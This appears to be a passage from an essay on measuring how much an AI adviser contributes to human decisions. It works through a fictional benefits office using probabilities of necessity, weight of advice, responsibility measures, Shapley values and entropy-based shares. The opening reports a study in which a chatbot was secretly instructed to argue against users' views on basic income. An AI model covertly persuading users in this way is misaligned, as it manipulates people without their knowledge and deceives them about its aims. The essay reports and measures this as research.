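The judge in Wisconsin got the recommendation as part of the case, but users of a general chatbot may never raise the subject on which it could influence them. Removing its influence then changes very little. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* with 3,160 registered voters who used a chatbot the researchers had built. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned the voters to three groups for the next eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of these groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

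Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month, treated as a yes-or-no vote, by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21. The 1-point estimate has a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could easily be zero.

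The covert figure is an average over everyone in the group, including the 40 percent whose chatbot never mentioned basic income. To estimate the effect on people who did receive the argument, the researchers divided 0.034 by 0.51, because being in the covert group raised the proportion of people with at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. The result is about 0.07 standard deviations, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Timing may explain part of the remaining gap, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards. The covert conversations also contained less text about basic income, with a median of 54 words compared with 212 in the open one.

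Both figures are correct, but each estimates the effect of removing something different. The covert figure estimates what would change if a company deleted a secret instruction from a chatbot that people use for other things. The open figure estimates what would change if people did not have a particular conversation. A regulator worried about hidden manipulation needs the covert figure, while the open figure is closer to the case of the benefits office, where the AI comments on every claim. Neither figure compares having the chatbot with having no chatbot at all, and choosing a baseline is especially difficult for chatbots.

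### The chance that one ruling depended on the advice

A trial can put limits on the probability that the advice changed the ruling on a particular claim, but it can't establish whether it did. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines the probability of necessity as the probability that an event would not have happened without a particular cause, given that both occurred. For a claimant, it is the probability that the officer would have approved the claim without the AI's recommendation, given that the AI recommended denial and the officer denied it.

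Suppose a trial confirms the denial rates used earlier for one kind of claim: 90 out of 100 when the AI recommends denial and 60 out of 100 when officers have no advice. At least 30 of the 90 denials must have depended on the recommendation, because the total would otherwise not have risen by 30. At most 40 did, because officers working alone would have approved only 40. The probability of necessity is therefore between 30/90 and 40/90, or 33 and 44 percent. If *p*₁ is the rate of denial with the recommendation and *p*₀ the lower rate without it, the general formula is

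(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(*p*₁, 1 − *p*₀) / *p*₁.

The lower limit becomes the exact answer if a recommendation to deny never leads an officer to approve a claim they would otherwise have denied. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. It seems plausible for most officers, but not for one who reacts against the AI.

The same reasoning applies to the office's 86 correct rulings. The AI repaired between 16 and 30 of them, so the probability that any one of them would have been wrong without the AI is between 19 and 35 percent.

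Tian and Pearl report that courts have often held a party responsible if its action more than doubled the risk of harm. Doubling the risk guarantees a probability of necessity of at least one half, which fits the civil standard of "more probable than not". In the example, the recommendation raised the risk of denial by a factor of only 1.5. That increase alone would not rule out a probability of necessity above one half, but the upper limit of 44 percent does.

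Tian and Pearl define the probability of sufficiency as the probability that the cause would have produced the event in a case where neither occurred. Officers working alone approve 40 of the 100 claims, and a recommendation to deny would have turned at least 30 of those approvals into denials, so the probability of sufficiency is at least 75 percent. Although the recommendation was probably not necessary for a given denial, it would usually have been enough to reverse an approval. The results of this single trial therefore show the clash between necessity and sufficiency that Sartorio described.

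Probabilities of necessity are not shares either, because they can add up to more than 100 percent. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) considers a worker who smoked, was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. In its data, the risk of lung cancer is 4.51 percent with both exposures, 0.95 percent with smoking alone and 0.67 percent with asbestos alone. If neither exposure ever prevents cancer, the probability that smoking was necessary is (4.51 − 0.67)/4.51, or 85 percent, and the probability that asbestos was necessary is 79 percent. These add up to 164 percent because many of the cancers required both exposures.

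### Asking the officer before and after

A researcher can also study a single ruling by having the officer record a first answer, see the AI's advice and then give a final answer. Since the same person answers both times, the researcher seems to observe the ruling with and without the AI.

For answers on a numerical scale, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

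Suppose the officer first estimates that a claimant was overpaid by $400, the AI estimates $800, and the officer settles on $500. The officer has moved $100 of a possible $400, so the weight of advice is 0.25. It would be 0 if the officer had stayed at $400 and 1 if they had adopted the AI's figure. According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, studies of advice typically report a mean of about 0.3, so people tend to favour their own judgment. The mean can hide how individual answers changed. An officer who always moves 30 percent of the way towards the advice has the same mean as one who adopts it completely on 3 claims in 10 and ignores it on the others.

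The formula is undefined when the advice matches the first answer, because it then divides by zero. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study with numerical estimates, excluded the 2.33 percent of answers for which this happened. It would happen far more often with approvals and denials. If the officer's first answers are right on 70 of 100 claims and the AI is right on 80, the two must agree on at least 50 claims and could agree on as many as 90. The measure would be undefined for all of those. For the rest, it would be 1 if the officer accepted the advice and 0 if not.

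*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) warns that the ratio can also be unstable when the advice is close to the person's first estimate. If the officer's first estimate is $400, the AI's is $401, and the officer settles on $410 after finding another payslip, the weight of advice is 10. Researchers often cap values at 1, as in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*. This keeps a few extreme values from dominating the average, but it also discards evidence that something other than the advice changed the answer.

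Leaving out cases of agreement can miss some of the AI's effect, because agreement can make people more confident. Suppose the officer is only 55 percent sure that the claim should be denied and plans to telephone the claimant's employer. The AI also recommends denial, so the officer feels certain and closes the file without calling. The officer's answer is the same before and after the advice, but the call might have led to an approval. Asking the officer to rate their confidence before and after the advice would pick up some of this effect, provided the first rating comes before they have done all the checking they would have done alone.

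Asking for a first answer also changes how people decide. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes evidence that people stay too close to their own first estimate and so think less about the advice. An officer who has just written "approve" may therefore resist a recommendation to deny that they would have accepted if they had read it first. If so, the before-and-after design underestimates the AI's influence in an office where officers normally read the recommendation first. A control group that gets no advice avoids the problem, because no one in the trial has to give a preliminary answer.

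It can also be unclear why the officer changed the answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists using AI, notes that measures of this kind run into difficulty when the person and the adviser have the same information. The benefits officer and the AI read the same file, so rereading it might have led the officer to revise the first answer even without the AI's advice. To separate the two effects, researchers could ask some officers to review the file again without advice.

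People sometimes record a first answer as part of their ordinary work, without being asked to. In the Kenyan trial, the AI raised red alerts in response to what clinicians had already entered. Experts who reviewed 1,000 of these alerts judged that clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. These figures come closer to measuring changed decisions than the judges' rate of agreement does, although clinicians who expect the AI to check every entry may write their first one less carefully.

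### When the officer would have denied the claim anyway

Even knowing exactly what the officer would have done alone may not reveal the AI's contribution. Suppose a claim lacks a required signature. The AI detects this and recommends denial. The officer notices too, but would have followed the recommendation even without noticing. The officer would have denied the claim without the AI, so the AI's measured contribution is zero. The officer would also have denied it without noticing the missing signature, so the measured contribution of noticing is zero too. In cases like this, called overdetermination, either factor would have been enough alone, so removing them one at a time makes it look as if neither contributed.

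Zero is the right answer for a claimant who wants to know whether the AI cost them the payment, but it is less satisfactory for an investigator who wants to know what part the AI played. Removing the AI would also give zero if the officer ignored everything it produced, and an office where the AI's recommendation is enough to get a claim denied is surely different from one where it has no effect.

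Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a measure that separates these cases. They count the smallest number of other facts, *N*, that would have to change before the outcome depended on the factor in question. Its degree of responsibility is then

1 / (*N* + 1).

A factor's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that factor. If the outcome already depends on it, *N* is 0 and its responsibility is 1. In an 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each vote has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each of the winner's votes is already decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1.

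Responsibility is clearly a better measure than removal. For the claim with the missing signature, the denial would depend on the AI if we changed only one fact, the officer's discovery, so the AI's responsibility is 1/2. The discovery's responsibility is also 1/2, by the same reasoning. An AI that the officer ignores gets 0, because its recommendation wouldn't matter even if we changed the officer's own view of the claim.

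The measure doesn't generally produce shares that add up to 1, although the two halves do here. If the AI and the officer were both needed for a denial, each would have a responsibility of 1. If the agency installed a second AI that also noticed the missing signature, two facts would have to change instead of one, and everyone's responsibility would fall to 1/3. This is the kind of dilution that Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs objected to.

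The answer also depends on how we describe the sequence of events. Chockler and Halpern discuss Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. A simple model that includes only who threw gives each of them a responsibility of 1/2. A more detailed model that also includes whose rock hit the bottle gives Billy 0. It gives Suzy 1 if we allow the possibility that Billy's rock would have missed even if she hadn't thrown, and 1/2 if we rule that out as unreasonable because he throws accurately.

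If the officer had decided on denial before reading the recommendation, the AI is in Billy's position and its responsibility is 0. If the officer read the recommendation first and signed without checking the file, the AI is in Suzy's position. Its responsibility is 1 if we hold fixed that the officer never checked, and 1/2 if we assume that an officer without a recommendation would have checked and found the missing signature. Most people would probably find the second assumption more realistic. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refined definition of causation that takes account of what is normal. This definition gives a reason for choosing one assumption over the other, but someone must still decide what normally happens in the office.

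The calculation also assumes that we know what the officer would have done. Chockler and Halpern allow for uncertainty by averaging responsibility over the possible situations. When they do this from the point of view of a person about to act, they call the result the degree of blame. For example, in a firing squad of ten, only one rifle has a live bullet, and no one knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But if each marksman thinks the bullet is equally likely to be in any of the rifles, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

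An investigator could calculate a similar average for the claims that officers deny 90 percent of the time with the AI's recommendation and 60 percent without it. Assuming monotonicity, the recommendation was necessary for exactly a third of the denials, and the AI has a responsibility of 1 for those. For each of the other denials, its responsibility is 1/2 if the recommendation would have been enough without the officer's own doubts, and 0 if it would have made no difference. The AI's average responsibility therefore lies between 1/3 and 2/3. Considering only what would change if the recommendation were removed gives 1/3, so allowing for overdetermination could double the AI's figure, but a trial that only compares denial rates cannot show whether it should.

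Douer and Meyer reject the 1/(*N* + 1) measure for human-machine decisions. They object that it is deterministic and that it looks back at one known set of actions, though the claimant wants to look back. Their objection that is harder to answer is that people and machines are seldom complete substitutes for each other, and usually do connected parts of the same task. In the example, the officer and the AI found the missing signature independently, so we could imagine changing one discovery and leaving the other alone. But if the officer had checked for a signature only because the AI's summary mentioned one, then without the summary the officer wouldn't have found the problem either.

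## Can credit be divided into shares that add up?

In the fictional benefits office, removing the AI lowers the number of correct rulings by 16 in every 100, and removing the officer lowers it by 6. These figures can't be shares of the joint gain of 36, because they add up to only 22. The missing 14 come from overlap: on balance, either the AI or the officer could have got those rulings right without the other, so removing only one doesn't lose them.

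Removal effects can also add up to more than the total benefit. Sempere's essay *Shapley values* describes a case in which Alice and Bob each give $1,000 to a project that produces 15 units of benefit, but only if both donate. Each can therefore claim credit for all 15 units. Counting credit this way can lead people to choose badly. If each could instead fund a separate project worth 10 units, they would do more good in total by working apart, but each could claim more credit by staying with the joint project.

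Sempere instead recommends the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. It averages each party's marginal contribution over every order in which the parties could join, so the shares always add up to the total. Alice and Bob get 7.5 units each. Newton and Leibniz, who both invented calculus, each get half the credit, although removing either one would have changed nothing.

### The calculation for two parties

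With two parties there are only two orders. If the AI joins first, it raises the number of correct rulings from the default rule's 50 to 80. If it joins second, it raises the officer's 70 to 86. Writing *v* for the number of correct rulings, and *v*(∅) for the number under the default rule, the AI's credit is

½[*v*(AI) − *v*(∅)] + ½[*v*(both) − *v*(officer)] = ½(30 + 16) = 23.

The officer's credit is ½(20 + 6) = 13. The two credits add up to 36, and the AI's share is 23/36, or 64 percent. In the terms of *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, the AI's credit of 23 is halfway between the value of the AI on its own and the value it adds to what the officer already has.

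The main argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms listed in *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019). Efficiency requires the credits to add up to the whole gain. Symmetry gives the same credit to two parties who would add the same amount to any group. Nullity gives nothing to a party that never adds anything. Linearity means, for example, that a party's credit for two batches of claims is the sum of its credits for each batch.

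For the office's figures, these axioms give the AI 23 and the officer 13. We can split the gain of 36 into the 30 rulings the AI would add to the default rule on its own, the 20 the officer would add without the AI, and minus 14 for the overlap. Linearity lets us credit each part separately. The officer contributes nothing to the AI's 30, so the AI gets all of it, and likewise the officer gets all 20. The overlap arises only when both are present, so by symmetry we subtract 7 from each.

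Dividing the overlap equally is a fairness convention that no measurement of the office could confirm. The choice matters less when the parties barely interact. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a way to divide credit among language models working in a team and tests whether it agrees with the Shapley value on medical questions. In that test, three models solve separate parts of each problem without interacting, so each gets credit for what it adds. When an officer and an AI read the same file, their contributions overlap, so the choice of how to divide the credit matters more.

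### One office, several shares

The calculation also needs a score for every combination of parties, including those that never occur in practice. Changing only the scores for these hypothetical combinations changes the AI's share a great deal.

| Assumption | AI's credit | Officer's credit | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from the default rule; the AI could decide alone | 23 | 13 | 64% |
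| Start from no decision, worth zero; the AI could decide alone | 48 | 38 | 56% |
| Start from the default rule; the AI has no authority to decide | 8 | 28 | 22% |
| Start from no decision; the AI has no authority to decide | 8 | 78 | 9% |

Starting from the default rule assumes that the office would still rule on claims nobody examined. If the starting point is instead no decision, those claims are left undecided and count as zero correct rulings. The parties then divide all 86 correct rulings instead of the 36 above the default. Each gets half of the extra 50, which moves the AI's share towards one half.

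The assumption about authority matters more. The AI scores 80 alone only if the office automatically adopts its recommendations. In the actual office the AI can only advise, so a recommendation that nobody reads leaves the default rule in force. Counted that way, its solo score is 50, and it gets credit only for the 16 rulings it adds once the officer is there. The score of 50 fits the office's legal arrangements better, but a manager considering full automation would have good reason to use 80.

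In all four rows, removing the AI reduces the number of correct rulings by 16. The AI's share is less stable because it also depends on how well the AI would do without an officer and on what would happen with neither of them.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026), which divides credit among an AI system's successive actions, lists three other starting points. An analyst can compare each action with a random one, with the choice of a fixed reference system, or with what the same system typically does. The office's default rule is right as often as a coin toss, so it resembles the random baseline. The third comparison would give odd results for an AI that recommends denial on nearly every claim. Its recommendations to deny would each earn little credit or blame, even if removing the AI would reverse many of the denials.

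### Smoking, asbestos and the equal split

Luo and colleagues reach the same arithmetic in a different way, by asking what could have happened to one person, the worker with lung cancer whose probabilities of necessity for smoking and asbestos added up to 164 percent. To get shares that add up, they also use the risk with neither exposure (0.12 percent), alongside the risks with smoking alone (0.95 percent), asbestos alone (0.67 percent) and both (4.51 percent).

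They assume that neither exposure ever prevents cancer. The worker must then belong to one of five causal types, defined by what would have happened under each combination of exposures. Their main rule assigns all the responsibility to the active cause if there is only one, and half to each if there are two.

| Causal type | When cancer occurs | Smoking's share | Asbestos's share | Chance that the worker is of this type |
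|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergistic | Only with both exposures | 50% | 50% | 66.7–78.9% |
| Smoking only | Whenever the worker smokes | 100% | 0% | 6.2–18.4% |
| Asbestos only | Whenever the worker is exposed to asbestos | 0% | 100% | 0–12.2% |
| Parallel | With either exposure | 50% | 50% | 0–12.2% |
| Doomed | In any case | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |

Nobody can tell which type a particular worker is, so Luo and colleagues average the shares over the types. The averages are 51.77 percent for smoking, 45.57 percent for asbestos and 2.66 percent for the worker's background risk from factors such as genes or age.

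The rule gives exact figures even though most of the chances in the table are only ranges. One synergistic worker and one parallel worker produce exactly the same four risks as one smoking-only worker and one asbestos-only worker, so the data can't distinguish the two pairs. But the rule gives smoking a total of 100 percentage points for either pair, and asbestos the same, so not knowing which pair is present doesn't affect the figures.

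Writing *r* for the risk of cancer, smoking's share is

[*r*(both) + *r*(smoking) − *r*(asbestos) − *r*(neither)] / 2*r*(both).

Rearranging the top line gives ½[*r*(smoking) − *r*(neither)] + ½[*r*(both) − *r*(asbestos)], divided by *r*(both). This is the two-party Shapley value divided by the joint risk. Smoking adds 0.83 percentage points to the risk if it comes first and 3.84 if it comes second. The average is 2.335 points, which is 51.77 percent of the joint risk of 4.51 percent.

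Luo and colleagues' result clarifies the Shapley value by turning the split of the overlap into a judgment about individual cases. Accepting the figure means agreeing that two causes deserve equal shares both when each was needed and when either was enough. Sartorio's two criteria distinguish these situations, but the average doesn't show which of them occurred.

Other judgments give other shares, as Luo and colleagues show with three alternative rules applied to the same four risks.

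| Rule | Smoking | Asbestos | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split between active causes | 51.77% | 45.57% | 2.66% |
| Larger share for background risk | 32.55% | 30.07% | 37.38% |
| Smoking-oriented | 61.15–62.37% | 35.23–36.45% | 2.39% |
| Workplace-oriented | 40.20–41.42% | 56.19–57.41% | 2.39% |

The workplace-oriented rule suits someone who thinks negligent exposure to asbestos is worse than smoking. The rule assigns 60 percent to asbestos if the cancer needed both exposures. It assigns 20 percent to asbestos even if smoking alone would have caused the cancer, because the workplace was dangerous. This rule and the smoking-oriented one give ranges because they don't treat the two indistinguishable pairs alike.

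The main contributor therefore depends on the rule, even though the facts about the disease are the same. But when the researchers raised the risk from asbestos alone to an invented 4 percent, asbestos contributed more than smoking under all four rules. An agency could run the same check and report which party contributed more only if every defensible rule agreed.

Some institutions don't split responsibility at all. Luo and colleagues cite a 2011 case, *Sienkiewicz v. Greif*, in which exposure at work had raised a person's risk of an asbestos-related cancer by only about 18 percent. The UK Supreme Court still assigned full responsibility to that exposure because it had materially increased the risk. Online advertisers often give all the credit for a sale to the last advertisement the buyer clicked, even if an earlier one made the buyer receptive. An agency does much the same when it attributes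 every ruling to the officer because the officer signs last.

### Does the formula fit advice?

Luo and colleagues assume that the two causes do not affect each other. That is reasonable for smoking and asbestos, but the purpose of advice is to affect the officer's judgment. Suppose the two causes of a denial are the AI's recommendation and the officer's belief that the claim is weak. The formula requires an estimate of how often officers with that belief would deny the claim without the recommendation. If the recommendation produced the belief, removing the recommendation would remove the belief too. The formula would still treat the belief as a separate cause and credit the officer with part of an effect that began with the AI.

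An investigator could use the officer's initial view, formed before seeing the advice, as the second cause. This would separate the two causes more cleanly, as long as the officer has such a view and recording it doesn't change how the officer uses the advice.

The assumption that neither cause ever prevents the outcome also fails if the outcome is a correct ruling. On the 5 claims with wrong overrides, the AI alone would have ruled correctly, so the officer prevented a correct ruling. If the outcome is a denial, the assumption is the monotonicity assumption again, which seems plausible for most officers.

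The Shapley value still exists when a party does harm, but percentages become hard to interpret. If the default rule and the officer working alone would also have been wrong on one of those 5 claims, the AI's credit is half a correct ruling and the officer's is minus a half. These credits add up to zero because the final ruling is no better than the default, so neither can be expressed as a percentage of the total.

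*CAS* (2026) avoids this problem by ignoring the minus signs and dividing each credit by the total. On this claim, the AI and the officer would each get 50 percent. That figure measures how much each of them moved the result, but it would be badly misleading in a report on who deserved credit, because it gives equal shares to the party that was right and the party that overruled it.

### When one party influences the other

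Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, adapt the Shapley value to causes that affect one another. Their do-Shapley value scores each group of factors by the outcome that would result if someone set those factors to their actual values and let everything else respond. They prove that it is the only measure that meets four conditions: the contributions add up, causally irrelevant factors get nothing, factors with the same causal power get the same amount, and the contributions of any group come as close as possible to that group's joint effect.

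Defining the scores this way avoids the common error of crediting the AI with decisions that officers would have made without it. Suppose the AI tends to recommend denial when documents are missing, and officers would deny most of those claims anyway. The raw rate of denial after a recommendation to deny would then exaggerate the AI's effect. The do-Shapley value instead uses the rate that would result from imposing the recommendation, which a trial could estimate. Without a trial, the analyst needs a reliable map of which factors influence which, and data on those factors. The number of groups also doubles with each added factor, as *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) points out, so ten factors require 1,024 scores.

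But better causal information doesn't tell us how to split an effect that passes from the AI through the officer. Suppose the office denies half of all claims of some kind, and the officer always signs what the AI recommends. On one claim, the AI recommends denial and the officer signs. Imposing either the AI's recommendation or the officer's decision would raise the chance of denial from 50 to 100 percent, and then imposing the other would add nothing. The do-Shapley value therefore assigns 25 percentage points to each, so the officer gets half the credit even if they never open the file.

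Jung and colleagues also let the analyst restrict credit to factors that affect the outcome directly. The officer would then get all 50 points and the AI none. Frye and colleagues instead drop the symmetry axiom and average only over chosen orders. They suggest that if one factor completely determines a later one, we may want to give the earlier factor all the credit. If only the order with the AI first counts, the AI gets all 50 points.

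The AI's share of this denial is 50, 0 or 100 percent, depending on the version, even though all three are based on the same description of how the office works. Crediting only direct causes seems least suitable for studying advice, because an adviser never acts directly. Giving the AI all the credit would suit a case where the officer cannot refuse, but this officer could have read the file.

The order matters in the original office too. If the AI always comes first, it gets credit for 30 correct rulings and the officer for 6, so the AI's share is 83 percent. If the officer comes first, the officer gets 20 and the AI 16, and the AI's share falls to 44 percent. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) explains that the ordinary Shapley value splits interactions equally, while the asymmetric versions assign them to one side. Here, whoever joins second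 loses credit for the whole overlap of 14.

The right causal order isn't obvious. The AI's recommendation comes before the ruling, but the officer's training probably came before the agency bought the AI. In software such as *shapr* (2025), the user specifies the order.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) tests a Shapley split in a simulation resembling repeated advice. An AI recommends one of eight treatments for a patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and a clinician accepts or overrides the recommendation, for up to 20 rounds. In 600 simulated failures, the researchers found 8,728 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. Part of each improvement came through how the clinician and the AI would have responded in later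 rounds.

The effects through the clinician's responses and through the AI's did not add up to their joint effect, with discrepancies of up to 95 percent. Dividing the joint effect using the Shapley value removed the discrepancy. The clinician's share shrank as the simulated clinician trusted the AI more, and reached zero when the clinician never overrode the AI.

In one of the failures, the clinician followed a recommendation for mechanical ventilation in round 10. Overriding it with drugs that raise blood pressure would have given the treatment an 82 percent chance of success. About 54 percent of that effect came through changes in the patient's condition, and the rest through later decisions by the clinician and the AI. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that the clinician might not have been able to foresee how the AI would respond. In that case the clinician should bear 73.5 percent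 of the blame for the action instead of all of it.

It is sensible to want this split, because it separates effects the clinician could have foreseen from those that came through an unfamiliar machine. But the calculation depends on a simulator that can replay a treatment with one action changed. The researchers acknowledge that the causal assumptions behind it often fail in practice. A benefits agency also has no comparable simulator of its officers.

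### Dividing blame

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use the Shapley value to divide blame within a group. They begin with a hundred fishermen who share a lake. If ten or more overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so each believes his own restraint would make no difference. Judged individually, each has almost no blame, although together they killed the fish.

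Their solution is to measure the blame of every possible group first. A group is more blameworthy if it could have made the bad outcome much less likely at little cost. For a given alternative, its degree of blame is

(reduction in the chance of the outcome) × (*N* − extra cost) / *N*,

where *N* sets how much weight cost should carry. A group's blame is the highest value this formula gives for any alternative open to it. For example, suppose an officer could have cut the chance of a wrongful denial by 40 percentage points by telephoning an employer. If the call costs 15 units of effort and *N* is 60, the officer's blame as a group of one is 0.4 × 45/60, or 0.3.

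Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the whole group's blame among its members with the Shapley value. They rely on a theorem by H. Peyton Young, who replaced linearity and nullity with a condition called strong monotonicity. Under this condition, a member who adds more to the blame of every group in one situation than in another must receive at least as much blame in the first. Strong monotonicity is easier to defend than linearity as a rule for dividing blame.

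But the inputs can change the answer considerably. In Friedenberg and Halpern's main example, five members of a seven-person committee vote against a bill that everyone agrees should pass. One of the five believes that each colleague had a 60 percent chance of voting yes, and that social pressure could have raised it. Her blame is 0.073. It would be 0.120 if changing her own vote had cost her 500 units instead of 2,000, or 0.125 if she had thought that each colleague had only a 40 percent chance of voting yes. Friedenberg and Halpern let whoever applies the definition use either her own beliefs or the ones society thinks she should have had.

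An AI makes that choice harder. It isn't clear what beliefs to attribute to it, or what it would give up by recommending something else. And if Porter and colleagues are right that an AI cannot deserve blame, someone else would have to take its share. In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) add that Shapley-based methods tend to put more blame on whoever contributes more.

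Shares of blame can also create bad incentives. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) measures blame by how much better the parties could have done. It shows that a party's Shapley blame can rise when its performance improves. These invented figures show how this could happen to an officer who learns to compensate for one AI's particular mistakes.

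| | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rulings out of 100 | 84 | 86 |
| With the best possible officer and the present AI | 88 | 88 |
| With the present officer and the best possible AI | 94 | 88 |
| With the best possible officer and AI | 96 | 96 |
| Officer's blame | 3 | 5 |
| AI's blame | 9 | 5 |

Before learning, replacing the officer's methods with the best possible ones would gain 4 rulings with the present AI and 2 with the best AI, an average of 3. After learning, it would gain 2 and 8, an average of 5. The officer now gets more rulings right, but the officer's blame rises from 3 to 5 because the new habits suit only the present AI. The researchers prove that no rule can always avoid this problem if it divides all the blame, treats equal contributors equally and assigns no blame to those who contribute nothing.

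The Banzhaf index doesn't help. It averages a party's marginal contributions over every possible group instead of every order, and with only two parties it gives the same result as the Shapley value. With more parties, its shares of blame can add up to more than 100 percent. Suppose any two of four officials could have fixed a problem, but all of them ignored it. Each official would make the difference only when joining exactly one colleague, which is the case in three of the eight possible groups of colleagues. Each therefore gets 3/8 of the blame, for a total of 150 percent. The Shapley value gives each official a quarter.

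### What the axioms leave open

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) criticises the use of Shapley values to explain the predictions of machine-learning models. Those explanations divide credit among features of the data, such as age or income, but most of the paper's objections also apply to dividing credit between an officer and an AI.

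One difficulty is that the shares depend on who counts as a party. If a model uses two features that always carry the same information, counting them separately changes the credit of every other feature. In the benefits office, suppose the agency installs a second AI that always makes the same recommendations as the first, and no ruling changes. The officer now comes first in only a third of the possible orders and adds 6 correct rulings in the others. The officer's credit falls from 13 to about 10.7, and the AIs' combined share of the credit rises from 64 to 70 percent. Sempere, who favours the Shapley value, finds a similar effect in a vaccination programme. A charity that sends reminders gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one party, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary.

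Kumar and colleagues also question linearity, which they call additivity. Without it, other rules become possible, such as an equal split among all parties that contribute anything, which would give the officer and the AI 18 each. Kumar and colleagues quote game theorists who regard the axiom as mathematically convenient but not a harmless assumption, since the sum of two games often means little. This objection is weaker for the benefits office, because its score is a sum over separate claims. It would be strange if the AI's credit for the year differed from the total of its monthly credits.

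Their objection to averaging is harder to answer. People usually want an explanation that compares what happened with one particular alternative, but the Shapley value averages over many. Here it is 23, the average of two gains, and it doesn't measure either one. A manager thinking of cancelling the AI needs to know that it adds 16 correct rulings to the officer's work, and a manager thinking of using it without an officer needs to know that it gets 30 more rulings right than the default rule.

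Some of the averaged alternatives may also be unrealistic. Frye and colleagues mention a calculation on census data that could combine "never married" with "husband" in one imaginary person. In the office, a similar case might be an officer who has worked with the AI for years and suddenly has to rule without it. That officer might not score the same 70 as an officer who never had an AI, which would change the AI's share.

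The Shapley value can rank features misleadingly. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for some yes-or-no functions, a feature that appears in none of the minimal rules explaining a prediction can score higher than a feature that appears in some of them. Kumar and colleagues cite research in which many data scientists misunderstood a popular Shapley-based tool but still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready to use. A percentage for the AI's share of a ruling would be at least as easy to misread.

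The efficiency axiom is also open to question because it assumes that the whole gain belongs to somebody. Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge that the philosopher David Cooper would probably reject it. He compared some collective wrongs to the flavour of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine and can't be credited to any one of them. In the office, one could similarly credit the AI with the 16 rulings that depend on it and the officer with the 6 that depend on the officer, and describe the other 14 as secured by either alone.

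The axioms do justify the Shapley value for people who have agreed to divide a total and have settled the parties, the starting point and the score for each combination. The agency and the company that supplies the AI could agree to these terms in a contract and then split a bonus for the 36 extra correct rulings 23 to 13. A legislator or a claimant has not agreed to any of those terms, and would learn more from the four scores of 50, 70, 80 and 86 than from a share of 64 percent.

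## How much of the human's choice can be predicted from the AI's output?

An agency can calculate the information share from a record of what the AI recommended and what the officer decided. Any uncertainty about the decision that remains once the recommendation is known counts as the officer's part. Unlike the Shapley value, the information share doesn't require scores for hypothetical arrangements.

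### From entropy to a human share

Entropy is a measure of uncertainty from information theory. A result with probability *p* has a surprise of log₂(1/*p*), counted in bits. A certain result has no surprise, a result with a probability of one half has 1 bit, and a result with a probability of one quarter has 2 bits. The entropy of *X* is the average surprise of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities:

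*H*(*X*) = Σ *p*(*x*) log₂(1/*p*(*x*)).

In the fictional benefits office, the officer approves 50 of the 100 claims and denies the other 50, so a ruling has an entropy of 1 bit. If the officer approved 90, the rulings would be easier to guess and the entropy would be 0.47 bits.

Conditional entropy, *H*(*X* | *Y*), is the average uncertainty about *X* that remains once we know *Y*. When the AI recommends denial, the officer denies the claim 84 percent of the time and approves it the other 16 percent. The remaining uncertainty is 0.84 × 0.25 + 0.16 × 2.64, or about 0.63 bits. It is the same when the AI recommends approval, so the average is also 0.63 bits.

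The Responsibility Quantification model of Douer and Meyer, or ResQu, divides the second quantity by the first:

human share = *H*(ruling | AI's output) / *H*(ruling) = 0.63 / 1 = 63 percent.

An officer who follows the AI on 84 percent of claims still gets a share of 63 percent. Rare events are surprising, so even a few overrides leave a good deal of uncertainty. The next table shows the share for other numbers of overrides, assuming as before that they fall equally on approvals and denials.

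| Overrides out of 100 | Human share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 16 | 63% |
| 50 | 100% |
| 84 | 63% |
| 100 | 0% |

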